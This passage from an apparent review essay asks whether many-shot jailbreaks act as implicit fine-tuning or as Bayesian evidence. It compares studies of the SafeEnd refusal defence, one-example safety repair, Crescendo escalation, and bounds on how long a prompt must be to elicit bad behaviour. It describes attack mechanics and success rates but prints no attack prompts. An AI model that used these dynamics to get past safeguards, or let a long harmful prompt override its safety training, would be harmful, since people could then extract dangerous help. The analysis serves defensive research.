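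However, the first line of Chen and colleagues' derivation assumes the conclusion. It defines the activation that the prompt produces as the activation that the model would have after a gradient step on the demonstrations. Whether the two are equal is the question at issue. The calculus that follows is standard, but it only describes what a gradient step does. Sharma and Trivedi could use the same definition without this problem, because they wanted to imitate a gradient step and built a procedure to do so.

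The token patch does not fill this gap, because its formula does not involve the probability of the harmful answers. Chen and colleagues connect the patch to the gradient by pointing out that the prompt and the hypothetical training set contain the same text. But two procedures can compute different things from the same data, as the mean and median do.

The formula also fits poorly with the observation it is meant to explain, which is that the clusters on the map moved as demonstrations were added. The formula divides by N, so it averages the demonstrations instead of adding them up. If each demonstration alone would shift the activation by 1 unit, then one demonstration gives a shift of 1, and sixteen give 16/16, which is also 1. If the demonstrations vary, averaging more of them makes the shift less noisy, so the clusters should become tighter but stay where they are.

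Chen and colleagues could get growth by letting the learning rate η rise in proportion to N, which turns the average into a sum. Their formula for explicit fine-tuning does use a sum. But the derivation doesn't fix η, so the growth would be assumed rather than predicted. Sharma and Trivedi, who first used the formula, took an average and tested different numbers of examples on the base version of Llama-2-7B. Steering accuracy stayed largely the same on most behaviours, although it improved with more examples on one of them, a preference for short-term reward.

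The paper's claims vary in strength. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues write that the drift "can be interpreted as" implicit malicious fine-tuning, but in the methods section they write that they prove a functional equivalence. One limitation they list is that they rely on an approximation that leaves out architectural details. The weaker claim is reasonable, but it needs a test.

The obvious test is to fine-tune the model on the same 16 demonstrations, ask it the harmful question without them in the prompt, and plot the activation on the same map. Chen and colleagues define the weights of such a model but never train one. Four of them had already fine-tuned the same two models on harmful examples for an earlier paper. Their defence also comes from that paper.

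### One refusal as a repair after fine-tuning

That earlier paper is about real fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained several safety-trained models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then trained each damaged model on one further example, a general question about getting around security checks, answered with a short refusal. The attack success rates, in per cent, were these:

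| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After the refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Each model ended up slightly safer than it started. The repair also worked after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, and it did little harm to other skills. A Llama model that had learned to write database queries alongside the harmful examples scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after.

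The choice of example mattered. Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from existing test data, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat generate a refusal for each. They then searched these pairs for the one that best restored the original model's behaviour on harmful requests while keeping what the model had learned since. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 95.2%. A refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4%, while three general refusals reduced it to 0.3% or less.

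To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues studied the gradient that a refusal produces. They used singular value decomposition to split it into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 largest pieces held 92% of the gradient's squared size. The main directions of the gradient from one general refusal also overlapped with those of the average gradient over the whole candidate set, by 0.83 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Refusals of different requests therefore push the weights in much the same few directions, so one refusal can substitute for many. The paper adds that these directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, although its main analysis compares refusal gradients with each other.

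Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusal in their experiments. After training on dialogue summaries alone, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 30.9%. If a prompt acts like fine-tuning, a long prompt full of harmless summaries should weaken refusal too, at least somewhat. Testing this would also provide the harmless comparison that the map of activations lacks.

### The same refusal in a prompt

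In a defence called SafeEnd, Chen and colleagues put this refusal example in the prompt, after the attacker's demonstrations and the harmful request. The model then answers with its weights unchanged. On the fine-tuning view, the demonstrations push the activation of the request towards compliance, the refusal example pushes it back, and the two effects add.

With 32 demonstrations, the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench were these, in per cent:

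| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The two commercial models had little room for improvement, so most of the evidence comes from the two open ones. On Llama, SafeEnd did much better than MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, after which 25.0% of attacks still succeeded. SafeEnd also only slightly raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama wrongly refused in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, from 9.0% to 9.2%, while MUSE raised it to 28.0%.

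The paper gives two versions of the undefended rates. Its comparison of defences lists 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen at 32 demonstrations. But in discussing prompts of 32 to 256 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues write that Llama's rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations and that Qwen's rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over the range. The two accounts contradict each other for Qwen, and they agree for Llama only if its rate was the same at 32 and 64. The comparison may use each model's highest rate at any length. If so, SafeEnd would still be effective at 32 demonstrations, but it would lower Qwen's rate from 22.0%, not from 39.5%.

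If Llama's rate did peak at 64 harmful demonstrations, adding another 192 did not strengthen the attack. This does not rule out the fine-tuning view, since training also reaches a point where more examples change little. But it does not fit the idea that every demonstration strengthens the attack by the same amount.

SafeEnd's results on long prompts do not fit that picture either. Attack success rates stayed at or below about 4% on Llama and Qwen between 32 and 256 demonstrations. A single refusal with a fixed effect should have become much less effective against eight times as many harmful demonstrations. Chen and colleagues reply that the refusal produces an unusually strong gradient. They argue that safety training maps many kinds of harmful request to a narrow set of refusals, so a refusal example pushes the model in a concentrated direction, while harmful demonstrations push it in scattered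 ones. They did not measure either gradient.

The fine-tuning experiments offer a parallel, since training on one refusal repaired a model whether it had seen 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. This is the best evidence for the analogy, but it concerns only behaviour, and the two repairs differ in size. Zhang and colleagues trained on their refusal for ten passes, while a SafeEnd prompt contains its refusal once. If one demonstration amounts to one gradient step, SafeEnd uses about a tenth of the training.

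Chen and colleagues write that the refusal changes the activation at the harmful request. But attention passes nothing backwards, so a refusal placed after the request cannot change the request's activations. It can only affect the tokens that follow, including those where the answer begins. The formula could be restated for those tokens, but it would then no longer describe the harmful request moving back across the map. Chen and colleagues report no activations measured with the refusal in place, so whether anything moves back is unknown.

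SafeEnd also works against attacks that contain no stack of harmful examples, such as Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. On HarmBench, SafeEnd reduced Crescendo's success rate on Llama from 77.0% to 0.0%, a better result than against many-shot jailbreaking. This weakens the defence's link to the theory, which derives it from the need to cancel N harmful training examples. One could reply that the model's own compliant answers in earlier turns serve as examples, but then the theory would have to cover nearly any long conversation that goes wrong, and Chen and colleagues limit their analysis to explicit harmful demonstrations.

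### Why the refusal has to come last

Chen and colleagues also moved the refusal to other places in Llama's prompt. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench and on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
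| Start | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| End | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same refusal cut the success rate by less than 6 points at the start of the prompt and by almost 60 at the end. If the refusal and the 32 demonstrations each added one term to the shift, as in the formula, the refusal's position would not matter, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

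Chen and colleagues see this as support for their design. They write that a refusal placed just before the answer better counteracts the harmful influence that has built up. That describes the result, but their formula doesn't explain why the refusal's position matters. The argument about strong refusal gradients doesn't explain it either, because the gradient would be just as strong if the refusal came at the start.

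We can repair the fine-tuning view by assuming that the steps are large and happen one after another. Suppose compliance is a number that starts at 0 (always refuses) and can rise towards 1 (always complies). Suppose also that each harmful demonstration moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and each refusal moves it nine tenths of the way back to 0. After 32 harmful demonstrations, the number is 0.97. A refusal at the end lowers it to 0.10. A refusal after the first 16 demonstrations also lowers it, but the next 16 raise it to 0.83. A refusal at the start has no effect because the number is already 0, so the final value is still 0.97.

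The step sizes here are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in the table. Real fine-tuning can behave this way because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A model that already refuses also learns little from another refusal, since an example it gets right produces only a small gradient. If this version is right, a refusal in the middle of 32 demonstrations should leave Llama about as vulnerable as an undefended attack with 16. This could be tested, but Chen and colleagues give no success rate for 16.

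The Taylor expansion requires small steps and uses only gradients at the original, safety-trained weights. Under those conditions, order cannot matter and the refusal's gradient should be small. To explain the effect of position with this repair, Chen and colleagues would have to give up the derivation that is supposed to establish the equivalence.

A rival explanation, which needs no gradient, is that text close to the answer may have more influence on it than text further back. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models on harmless tasks and moved the same demonstrations around the prompt. Demonstrations at the start gave the most accurate and stable answers. Demonstrations at the end of the user's message changed over 30% of the predictions in question answering without making them more correct. This supports a recency effect in SafeEnd only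 indirectly, because Cobbina and Zhou did not study refusal.

Simple copying of the last answer would not explain SafeEnd either, because the model would then refuse harmless requests too, and it rarely did. More plausibly, a late refusal revives behaviour the model learned in safety training, which it applies only to requests that look harmful. The format may help, because every harmful question in the demonstrations began with the same words as the question in the refusal example, so the refusal reads as the latest entry in the series.

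### Refusals and warnings compared

Anil and colleagues had already compared two defences that change only the prompt, using Claude 2.0 and 205 harmful demonstrations. Placing 20 questions with refusals before the attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%. The other defence, a written warning that the coming question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse, lowered it from 61% to 2%. They report these figures for requests about deception in the main text, but in the appendix they describe 256 test questions from all harm categories.

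If each refusal cancels one harmful demonstration, 20 refusals leave 185 of the 205 demonstrations, and the attack should be only slightly weaker, which is roughly what happened. But if refusals produced the unusually strong gradients that Chen and colleagues describe, and their effects simply added up, 20 of them should have weakened the attack far more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, inserting ten refusal examples reduced the attack's success rate on Llama only from 63.5% to 55.0%, while one refusal at the end reduced it to 4.2%. If the weak refusals came first, both the sequential version of the fine-tuning view and a recency effect can explain all of these results.

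The warning is harder to explain as a counteracting gradient step. It contains no question and no refusal, so it doesn't demonstrate an answer that the model could become more likely to give. One could treat the warning as ordinary training text, but then every sentence in a prompt would count as an update, and the formula would lose its specific content. A simpler explanation is that the model follows the warning as an instruction.

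The comparison does not settle the matter, because Anil and colleagues changed two things at once. They put the refusals only at the front of the prompt, but put the warning both at the front and after the final question. The warning may have worked better because it was an instruction, because part of it came last, or both. Testing the warning at the front alone and the same 20 refusals at the end would separate these possibilities.

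## The case that demonstrations change the model's guess about which behaviour is wanted

On the Bayesian view, a safety-trained model can still comply with harmful requests, and a many-shot prompt makes it more likely to do so without the model relearning anything. Language models train on text by patient teachers, abusive trolls and people who will explain anything to anyone, and a model that predicts such text well has to be able to continue all of it. Safety training lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour, and demonstrations of compliance raise the posterior again.

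### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning this way, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words follow which. Short biographies, for instance, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the rest of a document well only if it infers the concept from the opening text. A prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", fits the biography concept, so the most likely next word is "Polish".

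Bayes' rule weights each concept by its prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, this relative weight shrinks exponentially, and Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions then approach the best possible ones as n grows. The joins between examples destroy some information about the concept, because few real biographies jump from "German" straight to another person's name. The proof requires each example to carry more information than the joins destroy. It also assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution included the right concept.

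The idea was tested on GINC, a synthetic dataset with five concepts and about ten million tokens. Small transformers trained on it became more accurate as the prompt gained more and longer examples. This improvement disappeared when the training data contained only one concept, or when the prompts were built from concepts absent from training. The models could use the prompt to select a task they already knew, but not to learn a new one.

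On the version of GINC with the smallest vocabulary, LSTMs, a type of recurrent network without attention, reached 95.8% accuracy, while transformers of three sizes scored between 60% and 85%. Selecting a concept on this data therefore doesn't depend on the attention sums that the gradient-descent constructions use.

### How long a prompt it takes

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to safety. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with prior probability p, and a well-behaved one, with prior 1 − p. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the ill-behaved component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small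 ε, and that this prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β) · (log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. It is a lower bound on the average evidence, in log-likelihood, that each further sentence from the ill-behaved component provides for that component. Because the prior p enters only through its logarithm, making the behaviour a million times rarer adds a fixed number of sentences to the attack. The theorem requires p to be above zero, so it would not apply if training removed the behaviour altogether. It also assumes that the two components stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, though a weaker version allows β to decay as a power law.

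Other results in the paper also treat ordinary text as evidence. If the developer puts a well-behaved passage at the start of the prompt, the length of attack text that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of that passage. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to supply more text than in a single prompt. The written warning that Anil and colleagues tested is also easier to describe as evidence than as a gradient step, because a warning about trick questions is more likely to appear in conversations where the assistant behaves well.

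Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to make the original disagreeable, and it did turn disagreeable at around that length. As the prompt grew, the two models' predictions for what came next also converged. Both models were given the prompt, however, so the convergence is weaker evidence of a link between prompting and fine-tuning than it seems. A test of equivalence would have to withhold the prompt from the fine-tuned model.

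Three sentences is far fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak. The behaviours in these experiments were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, rather than answers to dangerous requests. For these attitudes, Wolf and colleagues put log(1/p) at 18 to 30, a prior between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. If the prior for harmful compliance is similar and the attack takes a few hundred shots, each demonstration provides only about a tenth of a unit of evidence, compared with the 5 to 20 units per sentence that they estimated.

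Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained model. They conjecture that safety training makes a behaviour rarer but also easier to recognise, which helps the attacker. If training tripled log(1/p) and multiplied β by five, the main term in the prompt length would fall by 40%.

### The same argument in odds

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the Bayesian view into a curve that researchers can fit to data. Let ρ+ be the prior probability of the demonstrated behaviour and ρ− that of the alternative. Let P+ be the probability of a demonstrated answer if the first behaviour is in force, and P− its probability if the alternative is. After n demonstrations, the expected probability of the next such answer is

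[ρ+·(P+)^(Kn+1) + ρ−·(P−)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ+·(P+)^(Kn) + ρ−·(P−)^(Kn)]

K is an efficiency, which allows a demonstration to count for more or less than one full observation. It has nothing to do with the floor K in the power law. The formula is an average of P+ and P−, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two behaviours. Dividing one weight by the other gives a simpler statement:

posterior odds = prior odds × (P+/P−)^(Kn)

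Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds mean a probability of 50%. Each demonstration adds the same amount, K·log(P+/P−), to the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, this amount is measured in nats, and adding 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

For illustration, suppose that safety training has reduced the odds of harmful compliance to one in a million and that each shot adds 0.1 nats. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the odds become even after about 138 shots. Cutting the prior by another factor of a thousand adds log(1,000)/0.1, or 69 shots. These invented numbers give the following posterior probabilities:

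| Shots | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 2.2% | under 0.01% |
| 150 | 77% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The curve is S-shaped. Evidence builds up at a constant rate, but almost nothing seems to happen for the first hundred shots, and then the behaviour changes within a few dozen. Each tenfold reduction in the prior moves the curve 23 shots to the right without changing its shape. This gives a developer little protection when a context window can hold thousands of demonstrations.

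### What tuning changed in the fitted models

Arora and colleagues asked whether training against a behaviour lowers only its prior or also damages the model's knowledge of it. They first used GINC, a dataset whose true priors they knew. They trained small transformers from scratch on five equally common concepts, fitted the Bayesian law to the curves, and recovered roughly equal priors.

They compared the Bayesian law with a power law, a power law with limits at both ends, and a logistic curve. All four were about equally accurate when fitted to whole curves. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest typical error, 4.9% of the average probability, against 6.2% for the power law. When they fitted the first 10%, however, the power law was better on the three largest models.

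They next fine-tuned the models on text from one favoured concept, which suppressed the other four. The amount of tuning ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. Past a certain amount, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured concept, and larger models needed more tuning before this happened. Light tuning changed the prior much more than the probabilities within each concept. With more tuning, the models' knowledge of the suppressed concepts also deteriorated, so "nothing is relearned" describes light tuning better than heavy tuning.

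Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave a different result. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and increases the gap between their probabilities. It changed the probabilities within all the concepts, including the favoured one, which became less likely to produce its own correct tokens. As DPO progressed, all four laws fitted the curves worse. Many developers use this kind of preference training for safety, so safety training in real chat models may change more than the prior.

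Arora and colleagues tested the laws on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with one billion to 405 billion weights. The models were given two reasoning tests, three sets of yes-or-no personality questions and a many-shot attack built from HarmBench. For the attack, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would open its answer with a particular compliant phrase, rather than having a judge assess the answer. Averaged across all the tests, the typical error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for the logistic curve. Only one difference between the laws was statistically significant, and in that comparison the logistic curve had a lower error than the Bayesian law.

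The fits were much worse on the harmful requests than on the personality questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Bayesian law's typical error was about 2% for personality and 19% for HarmBench, and on the other six models the HarmBench error ran from 35% to 121%. All four laws did badly on most of these models, so noisy data may be the cause. Even so, the average fit is little evidence of how well the law describes harmful requests, which are what matter for jailbreaks.

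The most relevant evidence on what safety training does comes from comparing the pretrained Base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned Instruct version. Instruct had a lower fitted prior on unsafe behaviour, but with enough shots the posterior still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning "merely reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not its learnability".

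Their own appendix makes it doubtful that tuning merely changed the prior. If it had, P+ and K would be about the same in both models. On HarmBench, P+ was 0.85 in Base and 0.39 in Instruct. P+ is the level the curve approaches once the posterior has saturated, so tuning seems to have lowered the ceiling as well as the starting point. K rose from 0.015 to 0.035 on HarmBench but fell on all three sets of personality questions, for example from 0.155 to 0.064 on psychopathy. K alone does not determine the speed of learning, because the evidence per shot also depends on P+/P−. A curve fit can also attribute part of a change in one parameter to another. These figures don't prove that tuning damaged the model's knowledge of harmful answers, but they don't support the claim that only the prior changed.

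Arora and colleagues say that the behaviour of real models is compatible with a Bayesian reading. They don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian because, they say, the other laws fit equally well.

### Evidence that counts for less as it piles up

A good fit to a single curve is weak evidence when several formulas achieve it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set the Bayesian view a harder task, which was to predict how demonstrations combine with activation steering. They reasoned that a steering vector pushes the model towards a behaviour regardless of the prompt, as a change of prior would, while demonstrations supply evidence. The two should then add up in the log odds:

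log posterior odds = b + a·m + γ·n^(1−d)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. The last term is the evidence from n demonstrations, where γ sets its size and d, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later demonstrations count for less. If d is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as in the law of Arora and colleagues. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier work had found power laws in how models learn from prompts.

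They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, with up to 128 demonstrations and a range of steering strengths. They fitted the formula on some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others, and the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering towards the persona moved the S-shaped curve to the left, and steering away moved it to the right.

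The discount makes reducing the prior a better defence than the simple odds calculation implies, though a long enough prompt still overcomes it. If d is 0.5 and γ is set so that a prior of one in a million again gives even odds at 138 shots, the same thousandfold cut in the prior forces the attacker to add 173 shots, up from 69 in the earlier example, because later shots add less evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples to match observed behaviour and do not derive the discount from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian would have no reason to discount later examples if they were all independent and equally informative. One could justify the discount by saying that demonstrations in one prompt resemble each other and so repeat the same evidence.

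The additivity that Bigelow and colleagues found doesn't distinguish the Bayesian view from the fine-tuning view either. If each demonstration pushes the activations in roughly the same direction, as Chen and colleagues hold, its push would add to the steering vector's in the same way. The test covered one-word answers about personality, averaged over many prompts, which are very different from written answers to dangerous requests. Bigelow and colleagues also note that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

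### A property that Bayesian predictions must have

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for behaviour that no Bayesian learner could show. They used the martingale property, under which a Bayesian learner's prediction should not change, on average, when it fills in missing data with its own guesses. This property applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin flips.

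Suppose a Bayesian learner starts out thinking that every bias of a coin is equally likely, then sees one head. Its probability of another head is now 2/3. If it imagines the next flip, it imagines a head with probability 2/3, which raises the probability of heads on the flip after that to 3/4, and a tail with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. The average has to stay the same because imagining a flip gives the learner no new information about the coin.

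Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 coin flips, let them generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model. Over 25 generated flips, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the GPT-3 models mostly passed, while GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Over 100 generated flips, more models fell outside the range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a verbal test about patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

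Their data were small and artificial, as they acknowledge, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The failures also involve text that a model generates itself, whereas the attacker writes all the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt. These results are compatible with the weaker claim that demonstrations act roughly like evidence, but they make it harder to treat the fitted priors as real quantities inside the model.

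Exchangeability is a more direct problem for explaining jailbreaks, because the odds formula ignores the order of the demonstrations. Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy on GINC by 10 to 40 percentage points. The refusal example that Chen and colleagues moved around the prompt is harder to explain. If we treat their success rates on Llama as posterior probabilities, which is rough because the rates average over many requests, the refusal shifted the log-odds by about 0.2 nats at the start of the prompt and 3.7 nats at the end. The formula predicts the same shift in both positions.

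The Bayesian view can be rescued in much the same way as the fine-tuning view, by assuming the model allows for the behaviour changing partway through a conversation. Recent turns are then better evidence than old ones about what comes next, and a refusal at the end outweighs many earlier answers. This assumption is compatible with Bayesian inference and plausible for dialogue. But it invalidates the odds formula and the prediction that compliance keeps rising with the total number of shots, since old demonstrations gradually stop counting.

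### Where the two views agree and where they separate

On linear regression, Bayesian inference and gradient descent can give the same answer. Take the earlier examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a Bayesian who expects the weight w to be near zero, with a bell-curve spread, and who expects bell-curve noise in the data. The Bayesian's best estimate is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. Here Σxy is 10 and Σx² is 5. If λ is 5, the estimate is 1, which is the weight that one gradient step from zero reached with a learning rate of 0.1. A stronger prior corresponds to a smaller step.

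This match depends on the numbers chosen. If we add a third example, (3, 6), the Bayesian estimate with the same λ rises to 28/19, or about 1.47, while one gradient step on the summed error with the same learning rate gives 2.8, overshooting the correct value of 2. To keep matching the Bayesian estimate, gradient descent needs either a smaller learning rate as examples accumulate or many steps on an error that also penalises large weights, which converge to exactly the Bayesian answer. So a network that solves regression problems well may look like both a Bayesian and an optimiser. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026), which presents both readings of in-context learning, proposes comparing transformers with practically exact Bayesian predictions on small problems.

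The two views make different predictions when the examples show something the model does not already know how to do. Bayesian updating cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, and further examples change nothing once the posterior has saturated. Gradient descent can keep raising the probability of the demonstrated answers and can build new abilities. So if a prompt only selects among existing behaviours, a model that never learned to answer some kind of harmful request should stay unable to answer it however many compliant examples the prompt contains, while fine-tuning on enough of them could teach it.

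This test is hard to run on real models because nobody has a list of the behaviours they contain. Bigelow and colleagues also gave Llama a sentiment task with the labels swapped, and with enough examples it learned the new labels. A supporter of the gradient view could call that new learning, while a Bayesian could answer that "the labels are swapped" was already one of the model's hypotheses. Unless the Bayesian says in advance which hypotheses the model has, no successful prompt can count against the Bayesian view.

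## The case that in-context learning in real language models is not gradient descent

Sceptics of the fine-tuning view accept that a transformer can run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, but they doubt that language models trained on ordinary text do so. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims that go under the same name. The first is that, for a given task, some setting of the weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this for any well-defined task. The regression results of von Oswald and colleagues support the first claim. The fine-tuning view needs the second, because many-shot jailbreaks work on chat models whose weights nobody designed to run gradient descent.

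### Constructed weights and real ones

Shen and colleagues first compared the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction with those of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 pretrained model. In the construction, the key and query matrices copy the input part of each token and ignore the rest. In a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would have to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices had far fewer entries near zero. The construction also divides the learning rate by the number of examples in the prompt. A pretrained model's weights can't contain that number, because training fixes them before anyone writes the prompt.

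The argument from zeros is weaker than the percentage suggests, because rotating the coordinates of a model's activations would fill these matrices with non-zero entries without changing what the layer computes. The argument about the learning rate is stronger, although a model could count its examples in an earlier layer. Both arguments address one particular construction, and other weights might also implement gradient descent.

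### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

Shen and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving LLaMA-7B the same examples in the prompt and through fine-tuning. They put one, two, four or eight demonstrations in the prompt, drawn from four classification datasets covering news topics, sentiment and logical inference. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on those demonstrations for 200 passes, at four learning rates, and tested the copies without demonstrations in the prompt. Some theories hold that the implicit learning happens in only part of the network, so the researchers also tried training just the value matrix of a single middle or late layer.

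Shen and colleagues compared the results on three measures. Accuracy was the share of questions for which the model's most probable next token, out of its whole vocabulary, was the right label. Token overlap was the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two models had in common. Overlap cosine similarity compared the probabilities of the shared tokens and gave a lower score when fewer tokens were shared. For reference, they also compared the prompted model with itself after reordering its demonstrations.

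Two prompts with the same examples in different orders gave much more similar outputs than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did, whichever kind of fine-tuning was used. Prompting was also more accurate in most settings and improved faster as examples were added. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy, depending on the dataset, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model recognises a task it has already learned, which is close to the Bayesian view.

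However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had little overlap with each other, so a low score for prompting doesn't rule out that some other training run would match it. Making two hundred passes over eight examples is also very different from taking the single small step per demonstration that Chen and colleagues have in mind. The experiment does show that none of the obvious ways of fine-tuning LLaMA-7B reproduced the prompt's effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

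### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues also make an argument that depends less on the choice of training run. If two procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients, so the order of the examples doesn't change its result, but it does affect a language model's response to a prompt. According to *Order Matters* (2025), earlier work found that just reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

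They put eight news headlines in ten random orders and measured how much the probability of each possible next token varied. The probabilities varied much more in the prompted LLaMA-7B than in the fine-tuned copies, including those trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The same was true for Qwen-7B and GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights.

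The argument first circulated in 2023. Deutch, Magar and colleagues replied in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that the mismatch is easy to fix by training on the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, because order then matters for training too. This answers the argument from averaging, but in the measurements, one-at-a-time training was still less sensitive to order than prompting. Those measurements were taken every 20 passes, and sensitivity to order declined as training went on, so the gap might be smaller after a single pass.

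Order matters for jailbreaks too, since the refusal example in Chen and colleagues' defence worked only near the end of the prompt. The objection about order doesn't apply to the token patch, because its formula starts from the activations that the prompt produced in its actual order. For the same reason, the formula can't predict the effect of a different order.

### Similarity scores from untrained networks

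Deutch and colleagues are also sceptical, and mainly criticised the evidence from Dai and colleagues that prompting and fine-tuning change a GPT model's attention output in similar directions. Dai and colleagues had scaled every activation to the same length before measuring how it had changed, which makes changes look similar when they are not.

Suppose the activation without examples is a vector z of length 1, and we separately add two unrelated random vectors to it, r and r′. Both are perpendicular to z and to each other, and each has a squared length of 3. Each sum then has length 2, so scaling it to length 1 halves it. Subtracting z leaves (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Because both contain −z/2, their cosine similarity is 0.25, higher than the 0.186 and 0.225 that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity for the smaller GPT model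 fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then ran the same comparison on a network with random weights, where any similarity has nothing to do with in-context learning. These are the corrected scores for the attention output and for the attention map, which records how strongly each token draws on the others:

| Dataset | Output, trained | Output, untrained | Map, trained | Map, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
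| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

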